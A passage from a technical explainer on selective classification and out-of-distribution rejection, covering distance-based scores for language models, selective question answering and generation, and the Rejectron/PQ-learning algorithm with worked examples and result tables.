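Not knowing p_out is worse, because it can reverse the ranking even when α is known. In the bell-curve example, a faulty sensor that returns any value between −20 and 20 makes r about 0.1 at x = 0 and very large at x = 10. With α = β = 0.5, the expected costs are 0.27 and almost 0.5, so the selector should reject x = 10 first. Now suppose the familiar data stay the same, but faulty sensors get stuck near zero and return values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Then r is about 16 at x = 0 and almost 0 at x = 10. The expected costs become 0.49 and almost 0, so the selector should reject x = 0 first.

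Franc and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm trained only on familiar data can come arbitrarily close to the best SCOD selector for every pair of familiar and foreign distributions, however many examples it receives. The only exception is an algorithm with just one selector to choose from. The theorem does not rule out success under an assumption about the foreign inputs. For the neighbour distance, for example, Sun and colleagues assumed that foreign inputs are spread evenly outside the dense regions. That assumption fits the first faulty sensor but not the second.

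An unlabelled mixture of inputs from actual use removes the need for such an assumption, as long as later foreign inputs resemble those in the mixture. Narasimhan and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. With house numbers as the foreign test images, the learned estimator had an average risk of 0.221 when the mixture also contained house numbers. The risk rose to 0.289 and 0.315 with two mixtures of other foreign images, even though the share of foreign images was nine times as large. In the last case, the softmax score had an average risk of 0.321 without any foreign data, and the black-box estimator with the residual had one of 0.212.

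## Language models that decline unfamiliar text

A language model writes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of choosing one label from a list, so its output can be partly right. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on how to turn the probabilities of a whole sequence into a score for deciding when to abstain. Unlike the unfamiliar images in the previous section, a question from an unfamiliar source usually has a correct answer, and the model may find it.

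### Questions from several sources

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to answer questions by marking the part of a passage that contains the answer. The training data came from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Half of the 8,000 test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other collections, some of which use news articles or snippets of web pages. The model correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions, 40% to 48% of the questions from four of the other collections, and 18% of those from the fifth.

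The softmax score ranks answers poorly when a test set mixes SQuAD questions with questions from other sources. Among answers with a score of 0.6, about 80% were right if the question came from SQuAD and about 45% if it came from elsewhere, but a threshold on the score treats both groups the same. On test sets from a single source, the softmax score did about as well as the proposed method.

That method is a calibrator, a small second model that estimates how likely an answer is to be right. Kamath and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, with seven inputs: the five highest softmax probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. They trained it on 1,600 new SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from a known foreign collection, which was always different from the unknown foreign collection used in the test. The table gives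 averages over all 20 pairs of known and unknown collections.

| Selector | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Softmax score | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and known foreign data | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

At 80% accuracy, the model answers about 630 more of the 8,000 questions with the full calibrator than with the softmax score, a gain of 7.8 percentage points. Training on SQuAD alone, without foreign data, brings 5.4 of those points.

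The outlier detector is the same kind of random forest as the calibrator, with the same inputs, but is trained to predict whether a question comes from SQuAD. Even a perfect detector would do worse than the calibrator. It would accept all the SQuAD questions at 81% accuracy and could add only a few questions from outside SQuAD before accuracy fell below 80%, so its coverage would be about 51%. To do better, its scores would also have to separate right from wrong answers within SQuAD.

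Closeness to the training data still helped as one signal among several. Passage length differs greatly between collections, so it helps indicate which collection a question came from, although longer passages also contain more possible answers. The calibrator's coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 51.7% without passage length and to 24.6% without the softmax probabilities. The known foreign data helped most when they resembled the unknown data, as with two collections that both use web snippets. No collection helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

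### Distances for summaries and translations

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, applied embedding distances to models that write their own text. One model summarized news articles after fine-tuning on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with short summaries. The other translated English sentences into French. Both consist of an encoder, which turns each input token into a vector h_i, and a decoder, which computes a vector g_i for each output token. Averaging gives one vector for the input and one for the output:

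z = (1/L) · Σ_i h_i and w = (1/T) · Σ_i g_i,

where L and T are the numbers of input and output tokens.

There are no classes here, so one normal distribution describes all the training inputs and a second describes the human-written reference outputs. For the relative Mahalanobis distance, the background is general web text instead of the unlabelled training set, so a negative score means that a text is closer to the training data than to ordinary web text. For outputs, the background is the text the model generates from web text. This requires no reference summaries, and it includes the defects that appear when the model processes unfamiliar material.

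The obvious alternative is perplexity, which measures how surprising the model's own output is to it on average:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ_t log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x))

An output of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4. These probabilities are conditional on the input x, so perplexity measures how predictable the output is given x, but does not directly measure how unusual x is. A model can assign high probability to a stock phrase regardless of the input. For example, the BBC-trained summarizer sometimes summarized a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

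The table gives the AUROC for telling foreign texts from held-out BBC articles. The first two foreign datasets contain news and the other three contain forum posts or conversations. The classifier in the last row is a logistic regression trained to separate output vectors for the training data from those for the web background.

| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
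| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Plain distance, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Relative distance, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Relative distance, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Classifier, output | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Perplexity did worse than chance on CNN/Daily Mail because the model's summaries of those articles tended to have lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. In translation, perplexity had an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.66, while the relative distance of the input had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97 on every test set except one.

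The exception was a set of legal texts, where the relative distance scored 0.389. These texts share 48.8% of their distinct words with the training data, compared with 45.4% for held-out sentences from the training source. The model also translated them better than any other set, averaging 0.78 on BLEURT, an automatic quality score from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 for the held-out sentences. The relative distance failed to detect the legal texts as OOD, but keeping their translations was the right result for a selector.

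### Which outputs to keep

Ren and colleagues call the decision to show or withhold a model's output selective generation. They measure the average quality of the outputs that remain after the selector rejects a given share, since outputs are better or worse rather than right or wrong. To rank the outputs, they convert perplexity and distance into percentile ranks and add them. An output at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance scores 120, so the selector rejects it before an output at the 70th and 20th percentiles, which scores 90.

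People rated 100 summaries from each of four datasets. On a scale where 1 is best, the average rating was 0.70 for BBC articles, 0.62 for CNN/Daily Mail, 0.45 for Reddit and 0.38 for SAMSum. The next table gives Kendall's τ between each score and the ratings, with signs set so that higher is better. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of pairs whose order by score matches their order by rating, minus the share whose order doesn't match.

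| Score | BBC only | SAMSum only | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance, input | 0.015 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Relative distance, output | 0.053 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Classifier, output | 0.199 | 0.026 | 0.213 |
| Perplexity and output distance | 0.250 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

On familiar articles, distance is almost uncorrelated with summary quality, while perplexity is somewhat correlated with it. The input distance does well on the full mixture mainly because it separates datasets with different average quality, and its τ within each dataset is small or close to zero. The output distance also ranks summaries by quality within the unfamiliar datasets, perhaps because a bad summary often looks unlike anything a person would write. With only 100 summaries per dataset, the smaller differences may be noise.

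The classifier detects foreign text almost perfectly, but it is the worst predictor of summary quality on the mixture. It gives foreign news and foreign conversations similar scores, although the summaries of the news were much better. The relative distance of foreign news falls between those of the BBC articles and the conversations, which matches the order of summary quality.

Using distance together with perplexity to reject inputs moderately improved the outputs that users received. Averaged over all rejection rates, the human rating of the accepted summaries was 0.458 with perplexity, 0.474 with output distance and 0.478 with both. For translation, the BLEURT score was 0.627 with perplexity, 0.623 with input distance and 0.647 with both. The combination did marginally better than COMET, a separate network that other researchers had trained on human judgments of translations.

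### Closeness to an unknown training set

Both experiments began with a known training set for the task. Developers usually don't publish a general-purpose language model's pretraining data, and those data cover so much of the web that few texts are clearly outside them. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution text as blurry for this reason.

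A user can still compute the distance to a smaller sample, but the result depends on the sample. In the eight-image example, if the user has only the four images of class A, the class B image at (7, 2) gets a Mahalanobis distance of 49 + 1 = 50 and appears very unfamiliar, although the network was trained on it. Similarly, a legal question may be far from a medical fine-tuning set and still be easy for a model pretrained on many legal texts.

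One solution is to measure distance only for a component whose training set is known. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) does this for a guard model, which classifies requests to a language model as safe or unsafe. It computes the Mahalanobis score from the guard's training data and flags distant requests. The distance shows whether the guard was trained on similar requests, which is what matters for its verdict, but not whether the language model was.

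Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, measure distance from the model's own good answers. They point out that comparing with the pretraining data would not be enough, even if it were available, because a model can perform badly on some of the tasks it contains. *LPDS* (2026) also measures distance from problems the model has answered correctly, which are variations of the same reasoning problem. A large distance means that an answer doesn't resemble earlier successes, whether or not the pretraining data contained something similar. Both methods use only successes, whereas Heng and Soh compare successes with errors.

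Researchers can also choose a model whose training data are public. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counted how often short word sequences occur in 1.3 trillion tokens of training text for the RedPajama-INCITE models. The counts predicted false statements only weakly on their own, but they added information beyond the model's probabilities. Because the counts require exact matches, a paraphrase of a well-covered fact can look new. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on simple stories without spelling mistakes, then added typos to the test stories, so the typos were certain to be unfamiliar. However, a model that has never seen a typo differs greatly from one trained on the web.

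### Results on newer models

Distances between whole texts have done poorly on general-purpose models. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion) on eleven summarization and question-answering datasets. In most cases, plain and relative Mahalanobis distances between average vectors ranked the answers about as well as chance. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues had already found the same in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024).

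Vazhentsev and colleagues got better results by computing a distance for each output token and then averaging the distances. Averaging the vectors first can hide unusual tokens. If 18 of 20 tokens lie at the mean of some feature, one lies 10 standard deviations above it and one lies 10 below, the average vector also lies at the mean of that feature, but the average squared distance is 200/20 = 10. Fitting the reference distribution only to good answers was also important, and improved the ranking on two datasets by 0.2 to 0.3 on the scale used in the table below.

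Their full method computes these averages at every layer of the network, compresses them into ten numbers, and fits a linear regression that predicts answer quality from those numbers and the probability of the whole answer. The table shows scores for Llama 3.1, with 0 for random rejection and 1 for a perfect ranking. For the last column, they fitted the regression on the other datasets.

| Dataset | Answer probability alone | With token distances | With token distances, fitted on other datasets |
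|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.681 |
| MedQUAD, medical questions | 0.356 | 0.575 | 0.304 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.122 |
| SciQ, science questions | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.598 |

The gains are large on some tasks, but two of the four turn into losses when the regression is fitted on other datasets. A different way of combining distance with probability held up better under the same test, with 0.770 on MMLU and almost no loss on MedQUAD. The regression also needs labelled answers, though a few hundred were enough on most datasets. Because it can give a distance a positive or negative weight, it may learn that an answer far from the reference at some layer is more likely to be good. The results therefore show that distances help predict errors, but not that distant answers tend to be wrong.

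Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 uncertainty scores on 12 combinations of four tasks and three models. Plain and relative Mahalanobis distance were each among the five worst scores in 10 combinations, and a third distance score was among the five worst in 7. They suggest that an invented answer need not look unusual, because it comes from the same model as the true ones.

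The design of the test also put distance at a disadvantage. Agnimo and colleagues fitted the distance scores on 1,000 examples from the same dataset as the test questions, so there was little unfamiliar text to detect. The questions in one task are about things that do not exist, which no training data could cover, but even these do not stand out from a reference sample of similar questions. The weak result is consistent with the one for the BBC summaries, where distance was almost unrelated to quality when the articles were familiar. The result does not show how distance would perform on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar text.

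The relative distance did much better in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which tested models that locate the element to click on a screen. Across five combinations of model and dataset, plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.51, while the relative version had one between 0.68 and 0.86. It is unclear why the same score works here but fails on written answers, though a click is a much shorter output than a paragraph.

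This is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. The text models in the two detailed comparisons have 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the newest date from 2024. Agnimo and colleagues had to use Llama 2 and an early Mistral model because human annotators had already marked the false statements in those models' answers. Distance scores also require the vectors inside the network, so a user who receives only text from a commercial model cannot compute these scores.

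## Rejectron: rejecting where consistent classifiers disagree

Most of the selectors so far are fixed before the first test input arrives. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points out a weakness in such selectors that a better score cannot fix. Suppose a selector accepts 9,000 of 10,000 familiar images and the classifier mislabels nine of those 9,000, so the selective risk is 0.1%. Anyone who finds one of the nine can submit it 10,000 times. The selector accepts every copy, and the selective risk rises to 100%. Filtering out exact duplicates would not help, because a slight change to one pixel makes each copy new. A certificate like SGR's remains valid, but it covers only inputs from P.

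This can also happen without an adversary. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019. COVID-19 then produced many similar scans, and a system that misses the abnormality in one may miss it in the others. Each scan can look normal on its own even though the cluster is suspicious.

A selector can avoid the problem by rejecting every input the classifier could possibly get wrong, but this often lowers coverage too much. Rejectron, an algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues, instead uses the unlabelled test inputs to decide what to reject.

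### Unanimous classifiers

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked how much a selective classifier can cover if it must never be wrong. They assume that the correct labelling, f*, belongs to a known class C of classifiers and that the training labels contain no mistakes. The version space is the set of all classifiers in C that reproduce every training label. Their strategy predicts with any member of the version space and rejects each input on which the members disagree. Since f* is a member, every accepted prediction is correct, whatever distribution the inputs come from and even if inputs are repeated.

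A threshold classifier on a line outputs 0 below a cut and 1 from the cut upwards. Suppose the training inputs 1, 2 and 3 have label 0, and 7, 8 and 9 have label 1. Any cut above 3 and up to 7 fits these labels. All classifiers with such a cut output 0 up to 3 and 1 from 7 upwards, so the strategy accepts those inputs and rejects everything in between.

No other strategy that guarantees zero errors can accept more inputs. If a selector accepts an input on which two members of the version space disagree, either member could be f*, so the prediction may be wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener remark that the usual practice of thresholding a soft classification score does not produce this optimal selector.

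How much the strategy covers depends on the class. For a finite class and n training examples, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the coverage is at least

1 − (|C| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n,

where |C| is the number of classifiers. With 100 classifiers, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is 99.3%. For an infinite class the coverage can be zero. Their example uses straight lines that separate points on two arcs bulging towards each other. The inputs with a certain label form polygons with corners at training points, and all other points on the arcs lie just outside these polygons.

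Interval classifiers, which output 1 between two cuts and 0 elsewhere, have the same problem. Suppose all 1,000 training inputs have label 0. The correct labelling could be 1 on a short interval inside any gap between neighbouring training inputs. A selector that must never be wrong therefore has to reject everything except the training inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues use intervals to show how unlabelled test inputs help. Suppose the classifier outputs 0 everywhere and the selector rejects only gaps that contain more than 50 of 1,000 test inputs. The interval on which f* is 1 lies inside a single gap. If the selector rejects that gap, it accepts no errors. Otherwise it accepts at most 50, or 5% of the test inputs. At most 19 gaps can contain more than 50 test inputs each. An average gap holds about 0.1% of P, so a selector that rejects 19 average gaps rejects about 2% of familiar inputs.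 If an adversary repeats an error more than 50 times, the selector rejects the gap that contains it.

### PQ learning

Rejectron extends this argument to every class with a finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have d = 1 because they can give a single input either label, but cannot label the left one of two inputs 1 and the right one 0. Intervals have d = 2, and straight lines in the plane have d = 3. A class of VC dimension d can label n inputs in at most about n^d ways, far fewer than the 2^n possible ways. Rejectron also relies on empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks a classifier from C that makes the fewest errors on a given set of labelled examples.

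Goldwasser and colleagues judge a selective classifier by two rates. The rejection rate on P is the probability that the selector rejects a new input from P. The unrejected error on Q is the probability that the selector accepts a new input from Q and the classifier mislabels it. An algorithm PQ-learns the class C if, for all distributions P and Q and every f* in C, the two rates sum to at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q, and the number it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. P and Q may differ in any way, but the same f* must label both, so the definition covers only covariate shift.

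Unlike selective risk, the unrejected error is a share of all inputs from Q. If the selector accepts 10% of Q and half of the predictions on those inputs are wrong, the unrejected error is only 5%.

It may seem odd to limit rejections on P when the user cares about Q. But P and Q may have nothing in common, and then rejecting all of Q can be the only safe choice. Without any limit on rejections, however, an algorithm could succeed by rejecting everything. As *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains, the limit on P also restricts rejections on Q to the extent that the two distributions overlap. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

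rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + TV(P, Q).

The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For the proof, one can produce an input from Q by drawing one from P and replacing it with probability TV(P, Q). If the selector rejects the result, then either it also rejects the original or the original was replaced.

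The bound can be very loose. In an example from the same paper, the training data cover 100 equally common species of mushroom, and the test data contain ten equally common species, nine familiar and one new. A selector that rejects nothing on P can reject only the new species, which makes up 10% of Q, but the total variation distance is 0.91, so the bound allows it to reject 91%. A sharper bound covers this case. It applies to the rejected inputs that are at most ten times as common under Q as under P, and limits their share of Q to ten times the selector's rejection rate on P.

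One run can also protect against several test distributions. The user blends P with k test distributions in equal shares, then runs the algorithm with this blend as Q and a tolerance of ε/(k + 1). The rejection rate on P plus the rates of unrejected errors on P and on each of the k test distributions then total at most ε.

### The algorithm

Rejectron takes n labelled training inputs, n unlabelled test inputs, a tolerance ε and a weight Λ, which is normally n + 1. In this section, h is the trained classifier, not a feature vector as in earlier sections.

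1. Choose h by ERM on the training labels, and begin by accepting every input.
2. Give each classifier c in C the score s(c) = (share of test inputs that the selector still accepts and on which c differs from h) − Λ · (share of training inputs on which c differs from h). Pick the classifier with the highest score.
3. If this score is at most ε, stop and return h with the current accepted region.
4. Otherwise reject every input on which c and h differ, and go back to step 2.

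With Λ = n + 1, differing from h on a single training input subtracts (n + 1)/n from a classifier's score, while the test inputs can add at most 1. Since h scores 0, the highest-scoring classifier agrees with h on all training inputs. When the labels contain no noise, h fits them all, and so does the highest-scoring classifier. Step 2 therefore searches the version space for the classifier that disagrees with h on the most test inputs.

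ERM can carry out this search. The algorithm builds an artificial dataset that contains each training input Λ times with the label h gives it, and each accepted test input once with the opposite label. A classifier with the fewest errors on this dataset has the highest score. Every round except the last removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds of rejection.

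We run the algorithm by hand on the threshold example. The training inputs are again 1, 2 and 3 with label 0 and 7, 8 and 9 with label 1, and h cuts at 5. The test inputs are 2, 4, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 8. With n = 6, the weight is 7, and we set ε = 0.2. The table gives the scores of four competitors.

| Cut of c | Test inputs where c and h differ | Training inputs where they differ | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
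|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | none | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 5.5 | none | 0.17 | 0 |
| 7 | 5.5, 6, 6.5 | none | 0.50 | 0 |
| 8.5 | 5.5, 6, 6.5, 8 | 7, 8 | −1.67 | −2.17 |

The cut at 7 has the highest score in the first round, above 0.2, so the algorithm rejects the region from 5 up to 7. (Any cut above 6.5 and up to 7 would tie with it and reject almost the same region.) In the second round the highest score is 0.17, and the algorithm stops.

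It accepts 2, 4 and 8. The labels of 2 and 8 are certain, but h gives 4 the label 0, which is wrong if the correct cut is at 3.5. So at most one of the six test inputs is accepted and mislabeled, although this would be one of only three accepted inputs. With ε = 0.1, the algorithm would run another round and reject 4 as well. It would then accept only 2 and 8, as the strategy of El-Yaniv and Wiener does.

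Now suppose the correct cut is at 3.5, and an adversary who knows this submits 2, 8 and four copies of 4. The competitor with its cut at 3.5 then differs from h on four of the six test inputs. It scores 0.67, and the algorithm rejects all four copies of 4.

### The guarantee and its price

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if f* belongs to C, then for any P and Q, with probability at least 1 − δ,

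unrejected error on Q ≤ 2ε* and rejection rate on P ≤ ε*,

where ε* = √(8d · ln(2n)/n) + 8 · ln(16/δ)/n

and the algorithm runs with ε = ε*.

The bound on errors follows from the stopping rule. The correct labelling f* is one of the competitors in step 2 and agrees with h on the training inputs, so its score is the share of test inputs that h misclassifies and the algorithm does not reject. When the algorithm stops, no competitor scores above ε, so this share is at most ε. This argument holds for any test sample, even one that an adversary has chosen. The factor of 2 in the theorem comes from extending the bound from the sample to new inputs from Q.

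The bound on rejections uses the fact that Rejectron never rejects a training input in the noise-free case, because every winner agrees with h there. It could still reject a large part of P by accident. Suppose we draw 2n inputs from P and split them at random into n training inputs and n fresh ones. If a fixed region excludes s of the 2n inputs, the chance that all s end up among the fresh ones is at most 2^−s. Rejectron's region depends on the data, but at most 2/ε classifiers from C determine it, so it can divide the 2n inputs in at most about (2n)^(2d/ε) ways. Multiplying this number by 2^−s shows that a rejection rate well above (2d/(εn)) · log₂(2n) is unlikely.

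A smaller ε therefore reduces errors but weakens the limit on rejections, and balancing the two gives the square root in ε*. The table evaluates the theorem for d = 10 and δ = 0.05, with n training inputs and n test inputs.

| n | Limit on rejection rate on P | Limit on unrejected error on Q |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28.6% | 57.2% |
| 100,000 | 9.9% | 19.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4% | 6.8% |

Without any shift, far fewer examples suffice. For the same d and δ at n = 10,000, a classical bound that El-Yaniv and Wiener quote limits the error rate to 1.8% with no rejections. The VC dimension in the table is also small. A linear classifier on the 512 features of a ResNet-18 has d = 513, and the limits are then 24% and 49% even with a million examples of each kind. At that sample size, the limit on rejections exceeds 100% once d passes about 8,600. A whole deep network has a far larger VC dimension,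 so the theorem gives no useful limit for it.

A better algorithm could not remove the square root. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class for which every algorithm's rejection rate on P and error rate on Q add up, on average, to at least a constant times √(d/n). For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the inputs are the integers from 1 to 80,000, all equally common under P. The correct label is 1 for ten unknown integers among the first 894, and Q draws only from those 894. The training sample contains only about 12% of them. Rejecting the rest means rejecting 1% of P, and labelling them 0 produces errors on about 1% of Q. More test inputs would not help, because they have no labels. The rates depend on d and n in the same way in the theorem and in this example, up to a logarithmic factor, but 1% is far below the theorem's limits of 28.6% and 57.2%, so Rejectron may do much better in practice than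 its guarantee.

A second theorem covers an adversary who knows the training data, h and the algorithm. The adversary receives n fresh inputs from P and may replace any of them. For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, inputs that the algorithm accepts but misclassifies make up at most 17% of the resulting test sample. Unmodified inputs that it wrongly rejects also make up at most 17% of the sample.

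This protection applies to the batch of inputs that the algorithm has processed. Once the accepted region is final, an adversary can look for a misclassified input inside it and submit that input repeatedly, so the user has to run Rejectron again on later batches. The method therefore suits tasks that allow some delay. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running a detector for offensive images once a day and flagging the rejected images for inspection. They also note that finding a cluster of unusual lung scans would be valuable even in hindsight.

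They warn against using PQ learning to make up for training data that leave out some groups. Commercial systems that classify gender from photographs have been highly inaccurate on faces with darker skin, and a selector might reject those faces more often, which can also do harm. They recommend collecting more diverse data or, in some cases, not using machine learning at all.

### Label noise

Without the assumption that some classifier in C is always right, the best achievable guarantee is weaker. If the best classifier in C has an error rate of up to η under both P and Q, no algorithm can guarantee that the rejection rate on P and the unrejected error on Q add up to less than √(η/8), however many examples it receives. For η = 0.02, this limit is 0.05.

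The proof uses a few rare inputs. With η = 0.02 there are ten of them, each with a probability of 1% under P, and every training label is 0. The correct label of one of the ten is 1, but noise always changes it to 0 in the training data. Under Q the ten inputs are equally common and have their correct labels. Rejecting all ten means rejecting 10% of P, labeling them all 0 produces errors on 10% of Q, and labeling them all 1 produces errors on 90% of Q. No choice gets the sum of the rejection rate on P and the error rate on Q below 10%. The general formula gives 5% because it allows for rounding the number of rare inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) states the limit as a tradeoff, in which the error on unrejected inputs is at least on the order of the noise rate divided by the permitted rejection rate.

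Rejectron can tolerate such noise if its user knows η and lowers the weight Λ, so that competitors may differ from h on some training inputs. Its guarantee then has the same square-root form as the limit, but with much larger constants. For η = 0.02, Λ is at most 2.5. Even with unlimited data, the theorem then guarantees only an unrejected error of at most 44% and a rejection rate of at most 80%.

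If noise flips each input's label with a probability below one half, an algorithm can learn the correct labels from additional noisy examples, relabel the training inputs and run Rejectron as before. But the proof requires on the order of n²d additional examples, which is a billion for d = 10 and n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

*Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) had already extended the 2010 strategy to noisy labels for the case without shift. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes this approach as removing classifiers that make more training errors than the best one and rejecting inputs on which the remaining classifiers disagree. Finding the classifier with the fewest errors is hard when labels are noisy, so Wiener and El-Yaniv approximated the strategy with a heuristic.

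### URejectron: selection without labels

URejectron is a version of Rejectron that chooses the accepted region from unlabelled inputs alone. In each round it looks for two classifiers in C that agree on the training inputs and disagree on as many accepted test inputs as possible, and it rejects the inputs on which they disagree. Goldwasser and colleagues prove nearly the same guarantee for it against an adversary. Since URejectron uses no labels, its accepted region can be used with any separately trained classifier, including one with many classes.

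In the threshold example, a cut just above 3 and a cut at 7 agree on all training inputs and disagree on the inputs 4, 5.5, 6 and 6.5. URejectron therefore rejects all four in its first round, whereas Rejectron accepts the input 4.

URejectron ignores the training labels, which can lead to needless rejections. Suppose four of six test inputs lie between 1 and 2, and both neighbouring training inputs have label 0. Every consistent threshold then gives the four inputs label 0, so Rejectron accepts them. URejectron rejects them because thresholds at 1.01 and 2 agree on the training inputs but disagree on all four test inputs.

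Finding the best pair amounts to training a classifier of the form "c and c′ disagree" to tell training inputs from test inputs. A single member of C may not be enough. No threshold can separate test inputs around 5 from training inputs on both sides, but the interval on which two thresholds disagree can. ERM over such disagreements is harder than ERM over C.

If P and Q were known, a simpler selector would work by rejecting every input that is more than 1/ε times as common under Q as under P. It would reject less than a fraction ε of inputs from P, and the unrejected error on Q would be at most the classifier's error rate on P divided by ε. With ε = 0.1 and an error rate of 1% on P, both limits are 10%. The selection rule for foreign inputs (SCOD) uses the same density ratio with a different threshold.

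Samples are generally too small to estimate this ratio. If a million inputs are equally common, two samples of 100 will share no inputs about 99% of the time even when P and Q are identical, so they look like samples from distributions that do not overlap. Rejectron and URejectron avoid the problem by considering only regions where classifiers in C can disagree.

### The experiment on handwritten letters

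Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. The training data contained 7,000 images of each of eight lower-case letters. Each of the two test sets contained 48,000 images, half of them new lower-case letters from the same source. In the natural shift, the other half were capitals of the same eight letters, which counted as the same classes. In the adversarial shift, the other half were altered copies of eight images, one per letter, that a classifier had mislabelled. There were 3,000 copies of each image, and each copy had the brightness of one pixel changed by at most 4 of 256 levels.

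The experiments used only the simplest form of URejectron, with a single round. A random forest or a small neural network learned to tell training inputs from test inputs, and the selector rejected images that looked too much like test inputs. A separate classifier labeled the images, with an error rate on ordinary lower-case letters of 3.6% for the random forest and 1.3% for the network. The paper's curves show that, with a suitable threshold, the selector rejected few inputs from P and the error rate among accepted images was low on both test sets.

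For comparison, they trained SelectiveNet, whose built-in selector uses no test inputs, with a target coverage of 70%.

| Test set | Rejection rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lower-case letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Natural shift, half capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Adversarial shift, half repeated errors | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet handled the capitals very well without seeing any in advance. It probably also rejected a fair number of lower-case letters, although Goldwasser and colleagues write that it rejected almost exclusively capitals. If it rejected 21% of the lower-case half, as it did on ordinary letters, then it rejected about 71% of the capitals, and lower-case letters made up nearly a quarter of its rejections.

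SelectiveNet failed on the repeated errors, as the theory predicts, but the figure of 76.78% is puzzling. Half of this test set consists of ordinary letters, on which SelectiveNet almost never errs. If it treated those letters as before, at most about 48% of the accepted images could be wrong. The figure may describe the adversarial half alone, though the paper doesn't say so. Its exact value also means little, because it depends on how SelectiveNet treats just eight images and their near-copies.

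The experiment confirms that a selector with access to test inputs can detect repetition that SelectiveNet misses. It does not test the full algorithm or its guarantee, because it runs one round with an ordinary classifier and omits the stopping rule that the proof depends on. It also does not show an advantage on natural shifts, where SelectiveNet already made few errors. On these shifts, a classifier trained to recognize test inputs tends to reject capitals whether or not the letter classifier can classify them correctly.

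### Disagreement and distance

Rejectron and the strategy of El-Yaniv and Wiener treat an input as close to the training data if all classifiers consistent with the training labels agree on it. This differs from geometric distance, as three inputs from the threshold example show. The distance rule in the table accepts inputs within 2 of a training input.

| Input | Distance to nearest training input | Labels from consistent thresholds | Distance rule | El-Yaniv and Wiener |
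|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | accepts | accepts |
| 6 | 1 | 0 or 1 | accepts | rejects |
| 1,000 | 991 | 1 | rejects | accepts |

Accepting the input 1,000 is safe only if the correct labelling is a threshold. If C also contains intervals, a classifier that outputs 1 from 5 to 20 and 0 elsewhere also fits the training labels, so the label of 1,000 is no longer certain. A user of Rejectron therefore has to choose a class large enough to contain the correct labelling but small enough to leave some labels certain.

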